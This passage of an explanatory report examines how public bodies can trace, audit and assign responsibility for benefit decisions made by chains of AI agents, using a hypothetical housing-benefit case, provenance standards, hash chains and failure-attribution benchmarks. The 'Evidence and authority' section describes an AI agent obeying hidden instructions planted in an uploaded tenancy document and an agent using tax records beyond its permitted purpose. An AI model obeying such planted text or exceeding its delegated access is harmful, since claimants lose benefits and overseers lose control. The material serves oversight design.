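A legal duty can achieve little without a deadline, as Australia's experience shows. The 2022 law that introduced the discretion also required the head of the employment department to issue a Digital Protections Framework on matters such as fairness, transparency and freedom from bias in employment services. The department drafted one, then delayed it after the Robodebt inquiry so that it would fit the government's planned rules for all automated decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman replied that the department could have issued it and amended it later, which would have given jobseekers some protection in the meantime. The framework was still a draft when the department consulted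 the public in September 2026, more than four years after Parliament had required it.

#### Supervising agents across departments

In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025), Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner found that public bodies tend to rely on separate compliance units and one-off approvals, but agents need continuous supervision by people who understand the daily work. They concluded that agents worsen three existing oversight problems: monitoring systems after launch, connecting the people who set the rules with those who run the service, and co-ordinating departments.

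HMRC had all three problems without using any agents. The board reviewed the data sharing once, the staff who redesigned the letters did not consult HMRC's own customer specialists, and nobody was responsible for the whole path from the airline's records to the stopped payment. With agents, the path could also change more often, and the council that relies on the result might not hear about the changes.

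The National Audit Office recommended that HMRC reassess the risks whenever it cannot staff a programme as planned. The housing council would need to apply the same principle to every part of its chain. It should name one official who can pause the whole chain, require the database owner and the suppliers to tell that official about changes, and recheck a random sample of decisions after each change. If the official has doubts about the residence check, claimants should keep receiving their benefit until those doubts are resolved.

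## What must be recorded to trace a decision through several agents?

When a council learns that its travel database is missing return journeys, it must find out how the gap stopped one claimant's housing benefit and identify everyone else whose claim relied on the same data. It can't do either from its final letters alone, so it needs to keep provenance records, which show where each piece of information came from and what people or software did to it.

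### A common vocabulary

Most technical work on provenance starts from W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web. It describes any process with three building blocks:

- An entity is a thing, such as a database record, a finding or a letter.
- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. Searching a database is an activity, and so is drafting a letter.
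- An agent is anything that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. The word covers people, organisations and running software, so the official and the AI agents in the housing case all count.

Named relations connect entities, activities and agents. An activity "used" one entity, and another entity "wasGeneratedBy" that activity. The activity "wasAssociatedWith" the agent that carried it out, and one agent "actedOnBehalfOf" another.

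The relation "wasDerivedFrom" is harder to establish because it means that one entity influenced another. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes paint but never puts it on the canvas. The artist used the paint, but the picture does not derive from it. Similarly, software can automatically record that an orchestrating agent received six findings, but somebody still has to work out which of them affected its recommendation, and the standard does not specify how.

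"Delegation" also has a much looser meaning in the standard than in law. The term covers acting under a contract, following an instruction, or stepping in unasked as a volunteer. A log entry showing that an AI agent acted on behalf of the council therefore doesn't establish that the council had any legal power to use the agent that way.

### From the letter back to the missing journey

Suppose the council had recorded the housing claim in this form. An investigator could start with the letter and work backwards.

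| Link in the record | Question it answers | Answer in the housing case |
|---|---|---|
| The letter wasGeneratedBy the drafting step | What produced the letter? | One run of the drafting agent |
| The drafting step used the recommendation | What did the drafting agent work from? | The recommendation alone, without the travel or tax records |
| The recommendation wasDerivedFrom the residence and income findings | Which findings led to the recommendation? | "The claimant is abroad" and "the claimant earns too much" |
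| The recommendation step used the council's settings | What rule combined the findings? | Either warning is enough |
| The residence finding wasGeneratedBy the residence check | Where did the claim about living abroad come from? | The residence-checking agent |
| The residence check used a search result | What evidence did that agent have? | An outward journey and no return |
| The search result wasDerivedFrom the travel database | Where did the evidence come from? | The database as it stood on the day of the search |
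| The residence-checking agent actedOnBehalfOf the orchestrating agent, which actedOnBehalfOf the council | Who set the agent to work? | The council's benefits office |

The investigator can see the error by comparing the search result with the residence finding. If the database had instead falsely recorded that the claimant had emigrated, the finding would have matched its evidence and the fault would lie with the database.

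The missing return journey has no log entry, so an investigator can notice its absence only if the council kept the search terms and the complete result. If the council kept only the rows the agent quoted, the investigator could not tell whether the agent had searched for a return journey and found nothing, or had never searched for one.

The investigator also has to trace the income finding back to the other person's tax record. The search should start from the stopped payment. The official approved the letter after the drafting agent wrote it, so tracing back from the letter would miss the approval.

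The council could also follow the same links forward from the travel database, listing every residence finding that relied on a missing return journey and every payment that stopped as a result. The affected claimants would then not have to discover the fault themselves, as the families did when HMRC wrongly stopped their child benefit.

### Recording what agents read and wrote

The 2013 standard came before agents built on language models, so it has no specific place for a prompt (the text sent to a model) or the model's response. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds both. It treats each call to a language model as an activity that used a prompt and a particular model and generated a response. Each use of a tool, such as a database search, is another activity, linked to the model calls that informed it. Ordinary software steps go in the same graph, so an investigator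 can trace an agent's response back to the data behind it and forward to what happened next.

The system captures most of this without relying on the agent's own account. Developers put a short marker, called a decorator, above each tool's code, and whenever the tool runs, the system saves its input and output. Another piece of code wraps the language model and saves the prompt, the response, the model's name and provider, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. But the system will miss calls to any tool that a developer forgot to mark.

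The researchers, at two US national laboratories, tried the system on a workflow that imitated a metal 3D printer. For each layer of metal, a physics model predicted the effect of several options and an agent built on GPT-4o chose one. Each choice influenced the next, so one mistake could spread through the whole object. The researchers then put five example questions to the record:

- What chain of data led to a given choice?
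- What options did the agent have for the second layer, and how did it explain its choice?
- What prompt and response lay behind a surprising choice?
- How did a choice affect later layers?
- Where did faulty data come from, and how far did it spread?

This demonstrates that a benefits investigator can use such a record to answer their questions. Souza and colleagues did not measure how accurately people found faults using the record, or how much the recording slowed the system. Their implementation stored only each agent's name and identification number, although their design has room for version details. A council would need those details because it may have rewritten an agent's instructions between the decision and the appeal.

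### What a public body needs to keep

For the housing claim, a usable record would contain at least the following:

- The name, version and settings of each language model, and the full instructions that each agent received.
- A snapshot of the database records as they stood at the time. If the travel database later gains the missing journey, the agent's finding will otherwise look inexplicable.
- The search terms and everything the search retrieved, including empty results.
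- The output of each tool, including error messages. An agent can mistake a search that failed for a search that found nothing.
- The messages between agents in their original wording, because a change from "no return on record" to "the claimant is abroad" may happen in a single message.
- The version of the rule that combined the findings, and the section of the law that the council believed it was applying.
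- The authority each agent had: who granted it, what it allowed, and when it expired.
- What the official saw, what else they could have opened, how long they spent on the case, and whether they changed anything.

Much of this list goes beyond what a technician would need to run the software again. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) distinguishes between having enough data to replay a decision and having enough to judge whether the process was appropriate. The council might be able to repeat the residence check with the prompt, the model and the travel record. To judge whether the council should have relied on that check, an appeal body would also need to know what tests the council had run and whether any included a travel record with a missing journey.

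Solozobov, an independent researcher, rates four kinds of decision system on how fully they supply six groups of evidence, including the context of a decision, its logic and any human override. Software that follows fixed rules inherently supplies five of the six, while systems of AI agents supply none in full. Solozobov based these ratings on reasoning about how the systems work and did not test them on real logs. They are still a useful warning to a council that expects its logging for older software to be enough for agents.

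The official's part is hard to record well. A log can show that an official opened a case for 18 seconds and pressed "approve", but Solozobov accepts that such data cannot distinguish a real review from a ceremonial one. A very short time is good evidence that no real review took place, but a long time proves little, because the official may have been doing something else while the case was open.

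Solozobov also describes three levels of detail: a light record, a fuller one for a sample of cases, and a complete one. Sampling is a reasonable way to monitor a whole system, but it would be unfair to individual claimants. If the council fully recorded only one claim in 20, the other 19 claimants would have little to use in an appeal. It would be better to keep a complete record of every decision that refuses, cuts or stops a benefit, and to sample only the decisions that go in the claimant's favour.

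### Evidence and authority

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses two graphs, because a record of where information came from does not establish who allowed an agent to use it. The provenance graph tracks content, and the delegation graph tracks authority from a person, through the organisation and the orchestrating agent, to other agents and their tools.

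The delegation graph and the provenance graph can each show a problem that the other does not. Suppose a landlord uploads a tenancy document containing hidden text that tells any AI system to report that the tenant has moved out. The delegation graph looks normal because the residence-checking agent has permission to read uploaded documents and send findings, but the provenance graph connects the finding to the landlord's document. Now suppose the council lets its agents search tax records only to check income, and the residence-checking agent uses them to look up an address. The address may be correct and the provenance graph may show its source clearly, but the delegation graph shows that the agent had no authority to use tax records for that purpose.

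In a well-designed system, authority narrows as it passes down the chain. The orchestrating agent might be able to search both databases, while the residence-checking agent can search only this claimant's travel records, and only until the check is finished. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and concluded that few documented systems reliably trace every important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let people contest it afterwards.

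Their scheme treats the human user or the person whose data the system handles as the source of legitimate authority. That suits an assistant that books someone's flights, but a benefit claimant does not authorise the council to stop their payments. For public decisions, the chain should begin with the statute and the office that holds the power to decide, so that a court can see whether that power was properly delegated to the person who approved the result.

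### Following a claim between organisations

If a government department holds the travel data and a company runs the residence-checking agent, the evidence about one claim is in at least three places. A shared trace identifier helps an investigator bring it together. The orchestrating agent creates a random number when it opens the claim and sends that number with every request. Each organisation logs this trace number, along with a number for each step and the number of the step that triggered it. The investigator can then collect the entries and put them in order: the orchestrating agent requested a residence check, which triggered a travel search, which returned one journey.

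Tracing a decision is harder when organisations exchange data in bulk. For HMRC's child benefit checks, the Home Office compared lists of claimants with passenger records. An investigator could not find one family's match using a single identifier for the whole list, so each row would need its own.

An identifier can only connect logs that exist. In a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan points out that an agent may choose another company's agent while working, so the organisation using the system may not know which agents took part. Srinivasan would require a log entry every time one agent hands work to another, stating which agent acted, who developed it, what instructions it received and what it produced.

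A handover log is a good minimum, and it would show a court which companies were involved, but it would not fully explain the housing error. It would contain the instruction to check the claimant's residence and the reply that the claimant was abroad. It would omit the travel search made in between, because a database is not an agent and searching one would not count as a handover.

### Detecting altered records

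A public body that holds the only copy of a log could change it before an appeal. A hash chain makes this easier to detect because each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and even a tiny change in the data produces a different code.

If entry 40 records that the official spent 18 seconds on a case and someone later changes this to 180, the hash of entry 40 no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. They can replace the hash stored in entry 41, but that changes entry 41's own hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in entry 42, and so on to the end of the log.

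Someone who controls the entire log could alter an entry and recalculate every later hash. The council should therefore regularly send the latest hash to an outside body, such as its auditor, which can check that the log still produces the same hash. The auditor doesn't need to see personal data.

A hash chain protects only the records somebody has put into it. In the lawsuit over the cancelled US humanities grants, it could have confirmed that nobody had altered the 27 documents in the government's first record, but it would not have shown that thousands more were missing.

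### Does responsibility depend on provenance?

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, May 2026) argues that nobody can properly assign responsibility for harm by AI agents without detailed records made throughout a system's life. The main reason it gives is that parts that are acceptable alone can cause harm in combination.

The paper describes a hypothetical agent with several "skills", or add-ons that give it new abilities. Each skill passes a safety review, but together they break regulations. The paper does not specify the skills, but one could summarise a claimant's medical evidence for the benefits office, and another could email the landlord a summary of the claim. Each might pass review separately, but together they could send the landlord the claimant's diagnosis.

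Hu and colleagues want the record to support a calculation of each party's causal contribution, which they define as the probability of the harm given what happened, minus the probability if that party's relevant decisions were removed. A party is responsible in proportion to this contribution, provided that it could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions that could have prevented the gap, for instance through certification or monitoring.

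Including foreseeability is sensible because it separates a company that ignored a known fault from one that could not have known. But the formula gives a strange answer in the housing case. Suppose different companies supplied the residence and income agents. With both false warnings, the probability that the council's system recommends stopping the payment is 1. If the residence agent had been correct, the income warning would still have been enough, so the probability would still be 1. The contribution of the residence agent's company is therefore 1 − 1 = 0, and the same calculation gives 0 for the income agent's company. Better records would not change this result, because the problem is in the formula.

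#### What the experiments found

The paper also tests whether software can predict from an agent's log, while the agent is still working, that it is about to fail. The researchers converted logs from four sets of test tasks, including website use, customer service conversations and command-line work, into a standard format, then trained monitors to make this prediction from incomplete logs. The monitors did much better than chance, and better than a language model not trained for the job.

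One type of monitor sorts an agent's behaviour into a few states that a person can read and gives each state a risk score. In web tasks, a badly aimed search scored 0.510, compared with 0.038 for a search that suited the task. In customer service conversations, repeated lookups partway through scored 0.357, compared with 0.031 for greeting and identifying the customer.

These results support using monitors as an early warning. A council could have a monitor send a claim to an official when an agent begins to behave like agents that usually fail. The results do not establish who caused a failure, though, because the monitors learned only to predict failure. Hu and colleagues nonetheless treat the badly aimed search as a sign that the skill's developer had set poor limits on what the skill could retrieve, but a vague request from the user or a weakness in the language model could produce the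 same search.

Responsible parties can be identified without full records, as the paper itself accepts, so the claim that responsibility requires provenance is also too strong. The Robodebt inquiry reached detailed findings about ministers and officials from emails, briefs and testimony, without a provenance graph. Good records still matter because few claimants will have a royal commission to investigate their case. With a proper trace, a tribunal could find the same kind of error quickly.

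Critics say that such requirements cost money and favour large companies. The council should still bear the cost, because it is taking away someone's income and ought to be able to show why. Hu and colleagues give the critics a different answer, which is that records will help adoption because lack of trust holds back the use of agents, as with self-driving cars. This may persuade a business, but it is a weaker reason for the council, because people on housing benefit cannot switch to a council they trust more.

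### Standards and Singapore's framework

Several groups are working on common formats. According to Srinivasan, the US standards agency NIST announced an initiative on AI agents in February 2026 and made agent identity a research priority. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, has published conventions for logging agents' actions and tool calls. Two protocols, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, govern how agents communicate with tools and with each other. A W3C community group is developing open standards for agents to identify and find one another. Srinivasan thinks the main thing missing is a legal duty to use such standards.

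Singapore has gone further than most governments in describing good practice. In January, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presented the framework as the first comprehensive guide to help businesses deploy agents responsibly. The framework is guidance, not law. IMDA, the government body that regulates Singapore's media and communications industries, issued the current edition, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), in May, taking account of comments from more than 60 companies.

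The January edition recommended that each agent have its own identity, linked to a supervising agent, a person or a department. It also recommended that organisations record whether an agent was acting independently or for a particular person, and what authority it had received. The May edition adds that other systems should be able to verify an agent's identity cryptographically, and that one central system should issue and track all agent identities. It also suggests monitoring how often people reject an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond, since few rejections and fast responses may indicate rubber-stamping.

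IMDA recommends that agents communicate through structured fields instead of free text, mainly to stop unintended instructions from passing between them. This would be especially useful in the housing case. If the residence-checking agent had to choose between "return found", "no return on record" and "absence confirmed by other evidence", the doubt would be more likely to reach the next agent. The residence-checking agent could still choose the wrong option, but the council could easily count how often it did so.

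### Limits of a complete record

Even a perfect log records only what happened, not whether it was lawful. A full trace of a Robodebt decision would have shown the software dividing an annual income by 26, as its designers intended. A log can help more if it links each rule to a section of the law and to the date a lawyer last checked the rule. In Australia's jobseeker scheme, such a log could have shown that nobody had properly reviewed the automatic cancellations after Parliament changed "must" to "may".

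Detailed logs also create risks for the people in them. IMDA warns that agents which share information with each other are more likely to put sensitive data into logs by accident. Recorded data can still be used years later, as when officials consulted unproven suspicions in the Dutch tax authority's fraud register. The housing log would contain the false statement that the claimant was abroad, and a future agent that could search old logs might retrieve that statement and treat it as fact. The council should therefore prevent its agents from accessing its logs.

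One company in IMDA's guide, Terminal 3, limits the risk by keeping salaries and bank details in protected hardware and giving its payroll agent only reference codes. A residence-checking agent could not work entirely this way, because it has to read travel records. But the council could store personal data outside the hash chain and keep only the hashes in it. It could then delete the data once the time for appeals had passed, without breaking the chain.

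Storing the text would probably cost far less than adding proper logging to old databases, protecting the records and paying people to read them. The Borken pilot processed 1.3 million tokens for each application, or roughly 5 megabytes at about four characters per token. At that rate, 100,000 applications would need about 520 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

Some links will remain outside the council's control. An airline may never have recorded the return journey, and a company may refuse to reveal how it changed its model. IMDA advises organisations to look for products that log tool calls and access to data. If a product does not, IMDA advises choosing another or giving the agent less to do. For a public body, the limits on the agent should include not letting its finding stop a payment if nobody can trace where the finding came from.

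Running the agents again cannot fully replace a missing record, because their behaviour varies between runs and a supplier may have withdrawn the original model by the time of an appeal. Repeated runs can still show that a fault is likely to affect other people, for example if the residence-checking agent wrongly reports the claimant abroad in seven of 100 runs with the same travel record.

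## How reliably can the agent and step at fault be identified?

Even with a complete trace of the housing claim, someone would have to work out where the decision went wrong. Engineers call this failure attribution, which means identifying which agent caused a multi-agent system to fail, and at which step. Since 2025 researchers have tried to automate it, mainly by asking a language model to find the fault in the log. The best tools now identify the right agent in about 70% of failures and the right step in fewer than half. Those scores come from tests on web research tasks, not benefit claims, and they fall sharply on longer logs.

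### Two definitions of the step at fault

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call a step in a failed run a "decisive error" if correcting it would have made the run succeed. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the failure step as the earliest step after which every feasible continuation ends in failure.

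These can be different steps. Suppose that only the residence check goes wrong in the housing case, and that the council has added an agent to compare findings with their sources:

1. The residence-checking agent searches the travel database and finds an outward journey but no return.
2. It reports that the claimant is abroad.
3. The comparing agent approves the report.
4. The system stops the payment.

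Correcting step 2 would have prevented the payment from being stopped, so the residence-checking agent is at fault if fault lies with the earliest decisive error. But the comparing agent could still have caught the mistake at step 3, and the stopped payment became unavoidable only after that step. The comparing agent is therefore at fault if fault lies with the step that made the outcome unavoidable.

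If an official also had to approve the result, the claim would remain recoverable until they approved it. Read literally, the point-of-no-return definition would put the fault on the official, even one who had 18 seconds and never saw the travel record. Chen and colleagues limit this by moving the fault to a later checker only if checking was explicitly that component's job, so their labels depend partly on a judgement about duties. The "every continuation" condition is also too strict for language models, because their random variation makes a lucky recovery almost always possible. In practice, people have to judge when a run became hopeless.

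For *Failure as a Process* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues annotated 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. Half the runs contained their decisive error by step 7 and were beyond recovery by about step 12. The first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16.

### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang, Yin and colleagues created the first widely used test, Who&When, from logs of 184 failed attempts to answer questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Each question has a known answer. In 126 cases, a program had assembled a team of agents specifically for the question, and these logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system with an orchestrating agent, and have up to 130 steps.

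Three experts divided up the logs. For each log, they named one agent and one step at fault, explained the choice, and noted any doubt. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. They discussed the doubtful cases until everyone agreed, then checked one another's work. The labelling took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per log.

The researchers then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the same agents and steps in three ways:

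- Whole log: the model reads everything and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- Halving: the model chooses which half of the log contains the mistake, then halves that part again until one step remains.

The table averages the results across both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the question.

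| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The study's headline scores, 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, come from different methods. Reading the whole log helped the model compare the agents' roles, but with that method it found the exact step less often than random guessing would.

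### Results from 2026

#### Fuller traces

Who&When mostly records what the agents wrote. It leaves out the instructions and other text each agent received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this omission makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of Who&When's cases. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures from three systems. It includes each agent's inputs, settings and tool results, and lets researchers rerun the systems.

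The best method tested for reading a fixed log named the right agent in 54% of cases and the right step in 17% when it had only outputs. With the full trace, it named the right agent in 65.9% and the right step in 30.3%. Rerunning the system from suspected steps raised step accuracy to 33.3% but hardly changed agent accuracy.

These results are good evidence for keeping the inputs listed in the previous section, such as the search result behind the statement that the claimant is abroad.

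#### A model trained for the task

In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to identify the agent and step at fault. The network links each step to the ones before and after it, combines each agent's steps into a profile of that agent, and then reassesses every step against the profile of the agent that took it. On new logs from the same collection as its training data, it identified the right agent in 81.0% of cases and the right step in 63.3%.

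On Who&When, without further training, it scored only 45.7% for identifying the agent and 20.1% for the step. Its predictions were more useful as input to the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, raising that model's step score from 22.3% to 43.5%.

A council might therefore get good results by training a tool on its own agents' logs. But the tool's score would be weak evidence of how well it would work on another council's system, or on the same system after a supplier changed the model. The 63.3% may also overstate how well ASCon works, because some of the faults in its training collection were inserted deliberately, and a planted fault may be easier to spot than a natural one.

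#### Tracing how errors spread

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method called EMFA. It starts from the step where the failure became visible and works back through the information each step used. It then works forward, marking where an error entered, which steps passed it on and whether any step corrected it. It also looks separately for loops in which agents keep repeating an unsuccessful action. These searches produce up to four suspect steps, and a language model judges whether repairing each one would have made the task succeed.

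EMFA found the right step in 32.8% of the hand-built system's logs and 50.0% of the shorter ones, without being given the correct answers. EMFA does not rerun anything, so the result of its repair test is only a model's estimate.

#### The best current scores

The newest result comes from *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, November 2026), which also works back from the final output, following handovers between agents and distinctive numbers or phrases that recur. It then gives the language model a shortened log that focuses on the linked steps. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the correct answers supplied, CoLFA scored 69.6% for the agent and 46.2% for the step on Who&When. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the step score was slightly higher, at 46.7%.

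Scores are much lower on *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which contains 1,140 failures from coding, travel planning and other tasks. The logs of these failures average 156 steps.

| Method | Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCon with DeepSeek-V4-Pro (Jiang and colleagues) | Who&When | 67.4% | 43.5% |
| EMFA (Liao and colleagues), both log types combined | Who&When | 69.0% | 44.6% |
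| CoLFA with Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Luo and colleagues) | Who&When | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash (Luo and colleagues) | LongRCA | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| RCTA (Zhang, Feng and colleagues) | LongRCA | 51.1% | 24.1% |

Even the 51.1% is only 10.8 percentage points above the 40.3% that would come from always naming the agent role most often at fault in each group of tasks.

Some individual results are higher. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked leading models directly to find the fault. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of the hand-built system's logs. The best score for naming the right step in those logs was 39.3%, from Opus 4.8. Judging by the percentages, the test set had only 28 of these logs, so one log changes a score by almost four points.

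### Why the step is harder to find than the agent

The right agent is easier to identify than the right step partly because a log has fewer agents than steps. In a log with four agents and 80 steps, a random guess has a one in four chance of naming the right agent and a one in 80 chance of naming the right step. One agent may also act 20 times, so a tool can name that agent correctly but misidentify the agent's error.

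Errors can also stay hidden for a long time, as when a bad plan looks reasonable until an agent tries to carry it out. In the LongRCA logs, the labelled error comes a median of 48 steps before the end of the run. On Magentic-One's logs, Chen and colleagues found the right step in 52% of cases when the failure occurred in the last third of the run, but in only 8% when it occurred in the first third.

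The original housing case poses a different difficulty because it has two false warnings. Zhang, Yin and colleagues correct one step and assume that later steps also go right. Correcting whichever check ran first, residence or income, would then make the claim succeed, so the agent that ran it would take all the blame. Liao and colleagues correct one step and let the rest of the run unfold. Correcting either false warning would leave the other in place, so neither would count as decisive. Hu and colleagues' formula has the same problem. This is one reason to prefer measures that share responsibility among several causes.

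*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) notes that some failures have no single decisive mistake. Finding a mistake in a log also does not prove that it caused the result, because runs can succeed despite errors. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), 36.9% of successful runs contained errors.

#### Human labels are uncertain too

When two people labelled the same LongRCA log, they agreed on the role at fault 66.1% of the time and on the exact step 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of comparisons, the steps they chose were more than 20 apart. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts differed on the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept writing code first, so they would fault different steps.

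In and colleagues conclude that several answers can be valid at once, and that benchmarks understate models' ability by accepting only one. They have a point, because a tool can hardly agree with a label more reliably than trained people agree with each other. But another experiment suggests that accepting only one answer does not fully explain the low scores.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested causes directly, but in single coding agents rather than teams. The researchers took 47 failed runs, restarted the agent many times from different points in each, and counted how often it succeeded. If an agent succeeds in 60% of restarts from just before step 9 but only 10% from just after it, step 9 accounts for most of the lost chance of success.

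Four AI judges also read the 47 logs and named the first mistake in each. Only seven of their 188 answers matched the step with the largest measured drop in the chance of success. The researchers tested 95 of the steps the judges had named and found no drop at 64 of them. A human expert did only somewhat better, with no drop at five of the ten steps tested. A label can therefore identify a real mistake that made no difference, and a tool trained to match such labels will have the same problem.

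### What a tribunal could use such a tool for

A tribunal does not need to know which agent or step failed to restore the housing claimant's benefit, because it decides the claim afresh. Identifying the failure matters more when someone has to repair the system, find other victims or recover money from a supplier.

A tool that tries to identify the step at fault could still save the tribunal time. If it pointed to the residence report, a tribunal member could compare the report with the search result and see the error in minutes. If it pointed to the wrong step, a member who checked would lose those minutes but do no injustice. The danger is that a member might accept the tool's answer as a finding without checking it.

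That danger is greater in appeals than in the benchmarks, because the benchmarks contain only known failures, while a tribunal often has to decide whether the decision was wrong at all. Shen and colleagues gave their judges ten successful runs without revealing the outcomes. The two newest judges each reported a mistake in eight of them. The two older ones reported mistakes in four and three of them, but they found nothing wrong in about a quarter of the failed runs.

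Many public decisions also have no single correct outcome. Whether the claimant was abroad is a question of fact and so resembles a benchmark task, but two careful officials could disagree about whether someone's disability makes a move to another flat unreasonable, because that is a matter of judgement. Without a correct outcome, nobody can identify the step whose correction would have led to it. Even on factual tasks, withholding the correct answer reduced the step score on TraceElephant from 30.3% to 26.1%.

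The tools also select only from the agents and steps in the log. Before the run began, a manager set the council's rule that either warning is enough, so the rule may not appear as a step. A tool might likewise find no error in the log of a Robodebt decision, because the software followed its instructions.

#### The earliest error may not be the legal fault

In HMRC's child benefit checks, the earliest error was often a missing journey in the travel data, but HMRC received most of the blame because of how it used the data. A later official or agency can be at fault because it had a duty to check, even if someone else introduced the mistake.

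The benchmarks assign fault differently when an agent faithfully carries out a faulty instruction. LongRCA places the fault with the instruction, while TraceElephant can place it with a later verifier that should have caught the mistake. A council in dispute with a supplier could therefore choose the tool whose definition favoured its side. Anyone who offers such a result as evidence should have to state the definition used, the tool's error rate on comparable logs, and whether the tool was given the outcome.

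Restarting the agents would provide stronger evidence than asking a model to identify the fault. But Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 restarts per failed run, and could reconstruct only 74% of the runs they tried. That much work might be justified for a test case affecting thousands of people, but not for an ordinary appeal.

#### What the error rates mean for 1,000 decisions

Suppose that 1,000 people dispute their decisions, that every decision is wrong because of one identifiable error, and that the tool does as well as the best methods do on the benchmarks. The rounded results would be:

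| Kind of log | Right agent | Wrong agent | Right step | Wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like Who&When | 700 | 300 | 460 | 540 |
| Long, like LongRCA | 510 | 490 | 240 | 760 |

A more realistic group would include correct decisions. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 decisions are wrong and 400 are right. That is close to the aged care figures, where reviewers changed 59% of the decisions they either upheld or changed. The tool names a step in all 600 wrong decisions and is correct in 46% of them, or 276. It also reports a mistake in 80% of the 400 correct decisions, as the newest judges did with successful runs, which adds 320 false alarms. Only 276 of its 920 reports, or 30%, identify the right step.

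The 80% rate comes from just ten coding runs, so it could be far too high for benefit claims. If the rate were 10%, as it was for the human expert in the same study, there would be 40 false alarms, and only 276 of 640 accusations (43%) would be right.

The tools are more promising for audits. In the 2025 study, all three methods correctly identified which Magentic-One agent caused the most failures, even though they were often wrong about individual cases. An auditor could therefore use a tool to decide which of the council's agents to examine first. The auditor should still check a random sample by hand, because a tool that regularly misses early errors will miss them across the whole set.

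## How should responsibility be divided when several agents contributed?

Lawyers often begin with the but-for test, under which something caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In the invented housing case, neither agent's mistake counts as a cause under this test, because either warning alone would have stopped the payment. Hu and colleagues' formula gives both agents 0 for the same reason. Only the official's approval counts as a cause, because the payment would have continued if the official had rejected the letter.

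Legal scholars have a partial solution, the NESS test. Under this test, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The residence warning and the official's approval were together enough to stop the payment, but the approval alone was not. The residence warning therefore counts as a cause, and by the same reasoning so does the income warning. But the NESS test does not measure how much each cause mattered.

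### Degrees of responsibility

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a more formal definition of cause. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) explains it for a legal audience. An investigator first writes the situation as a causal model, which lists the facts that could have been different and the rules for how they affect one another. In the housing case, the main rule is that the payment stops if the official approves and there is at least one warning.

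One event then caused another if three conditions hold:

1. Both events happened.
2. The second depends on the first, either as things stood or after some change to the other facts. That change must not break the link: with the first event in place, the second must still happen, even if the steps between them are reset to what they really were.
3. The supposed cause contains nothing superfluous.

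To test whether the false residence warning was a cause, suppose the income check had been correct. The payment would then have stopped with the warning and continued without it, so the warning was a cause.

The resetting in the second condition matters when one potential cause takes effect before another. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern describe Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's would have broken it a moment later, but does not cause the damage. Similarly, if the orchestrating agent had recommended stopping the payment as soon as the residence warning arrived, the income-checking agent would have made a mistake without causing the loss.

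Chockler and Halpern score each cause as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the six voters who backed the winner scores 1.

In the housing case, the official's approval was already decisive, so k is 0 and the official scores 1. For each checking agent to be decisive, one other fact must change, the other agent's warning, so k is 1 and each scores 1/2.

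These scores add up to 2, so they are not shares of a whole. They measure how close each party came to being decisive. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) notes that such a number may mean little in itself but can still be used to rank causes. The scores also match intuition fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments in which they predicted how people assigned responsibility within groups better than a simple counterfactual test did. But this is evidence of how people judge, and their judgments may be unfair.

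### Shapley values

Researchers often divide a fixed total of responsibility using the Shapley value, which economists designed to share the profits of joint work. To calculate it, researchers go through every order in which the parties could join one at a time, and note whose arrival makes the payment stop.

| Order of joining | Whose arrival stops the payment? |
|---|---|
| Official, residence agent, income agent | Residence agent |
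| Official, income agent, residence agent | Income agent |
| Residence agent, official, income agent | Official |
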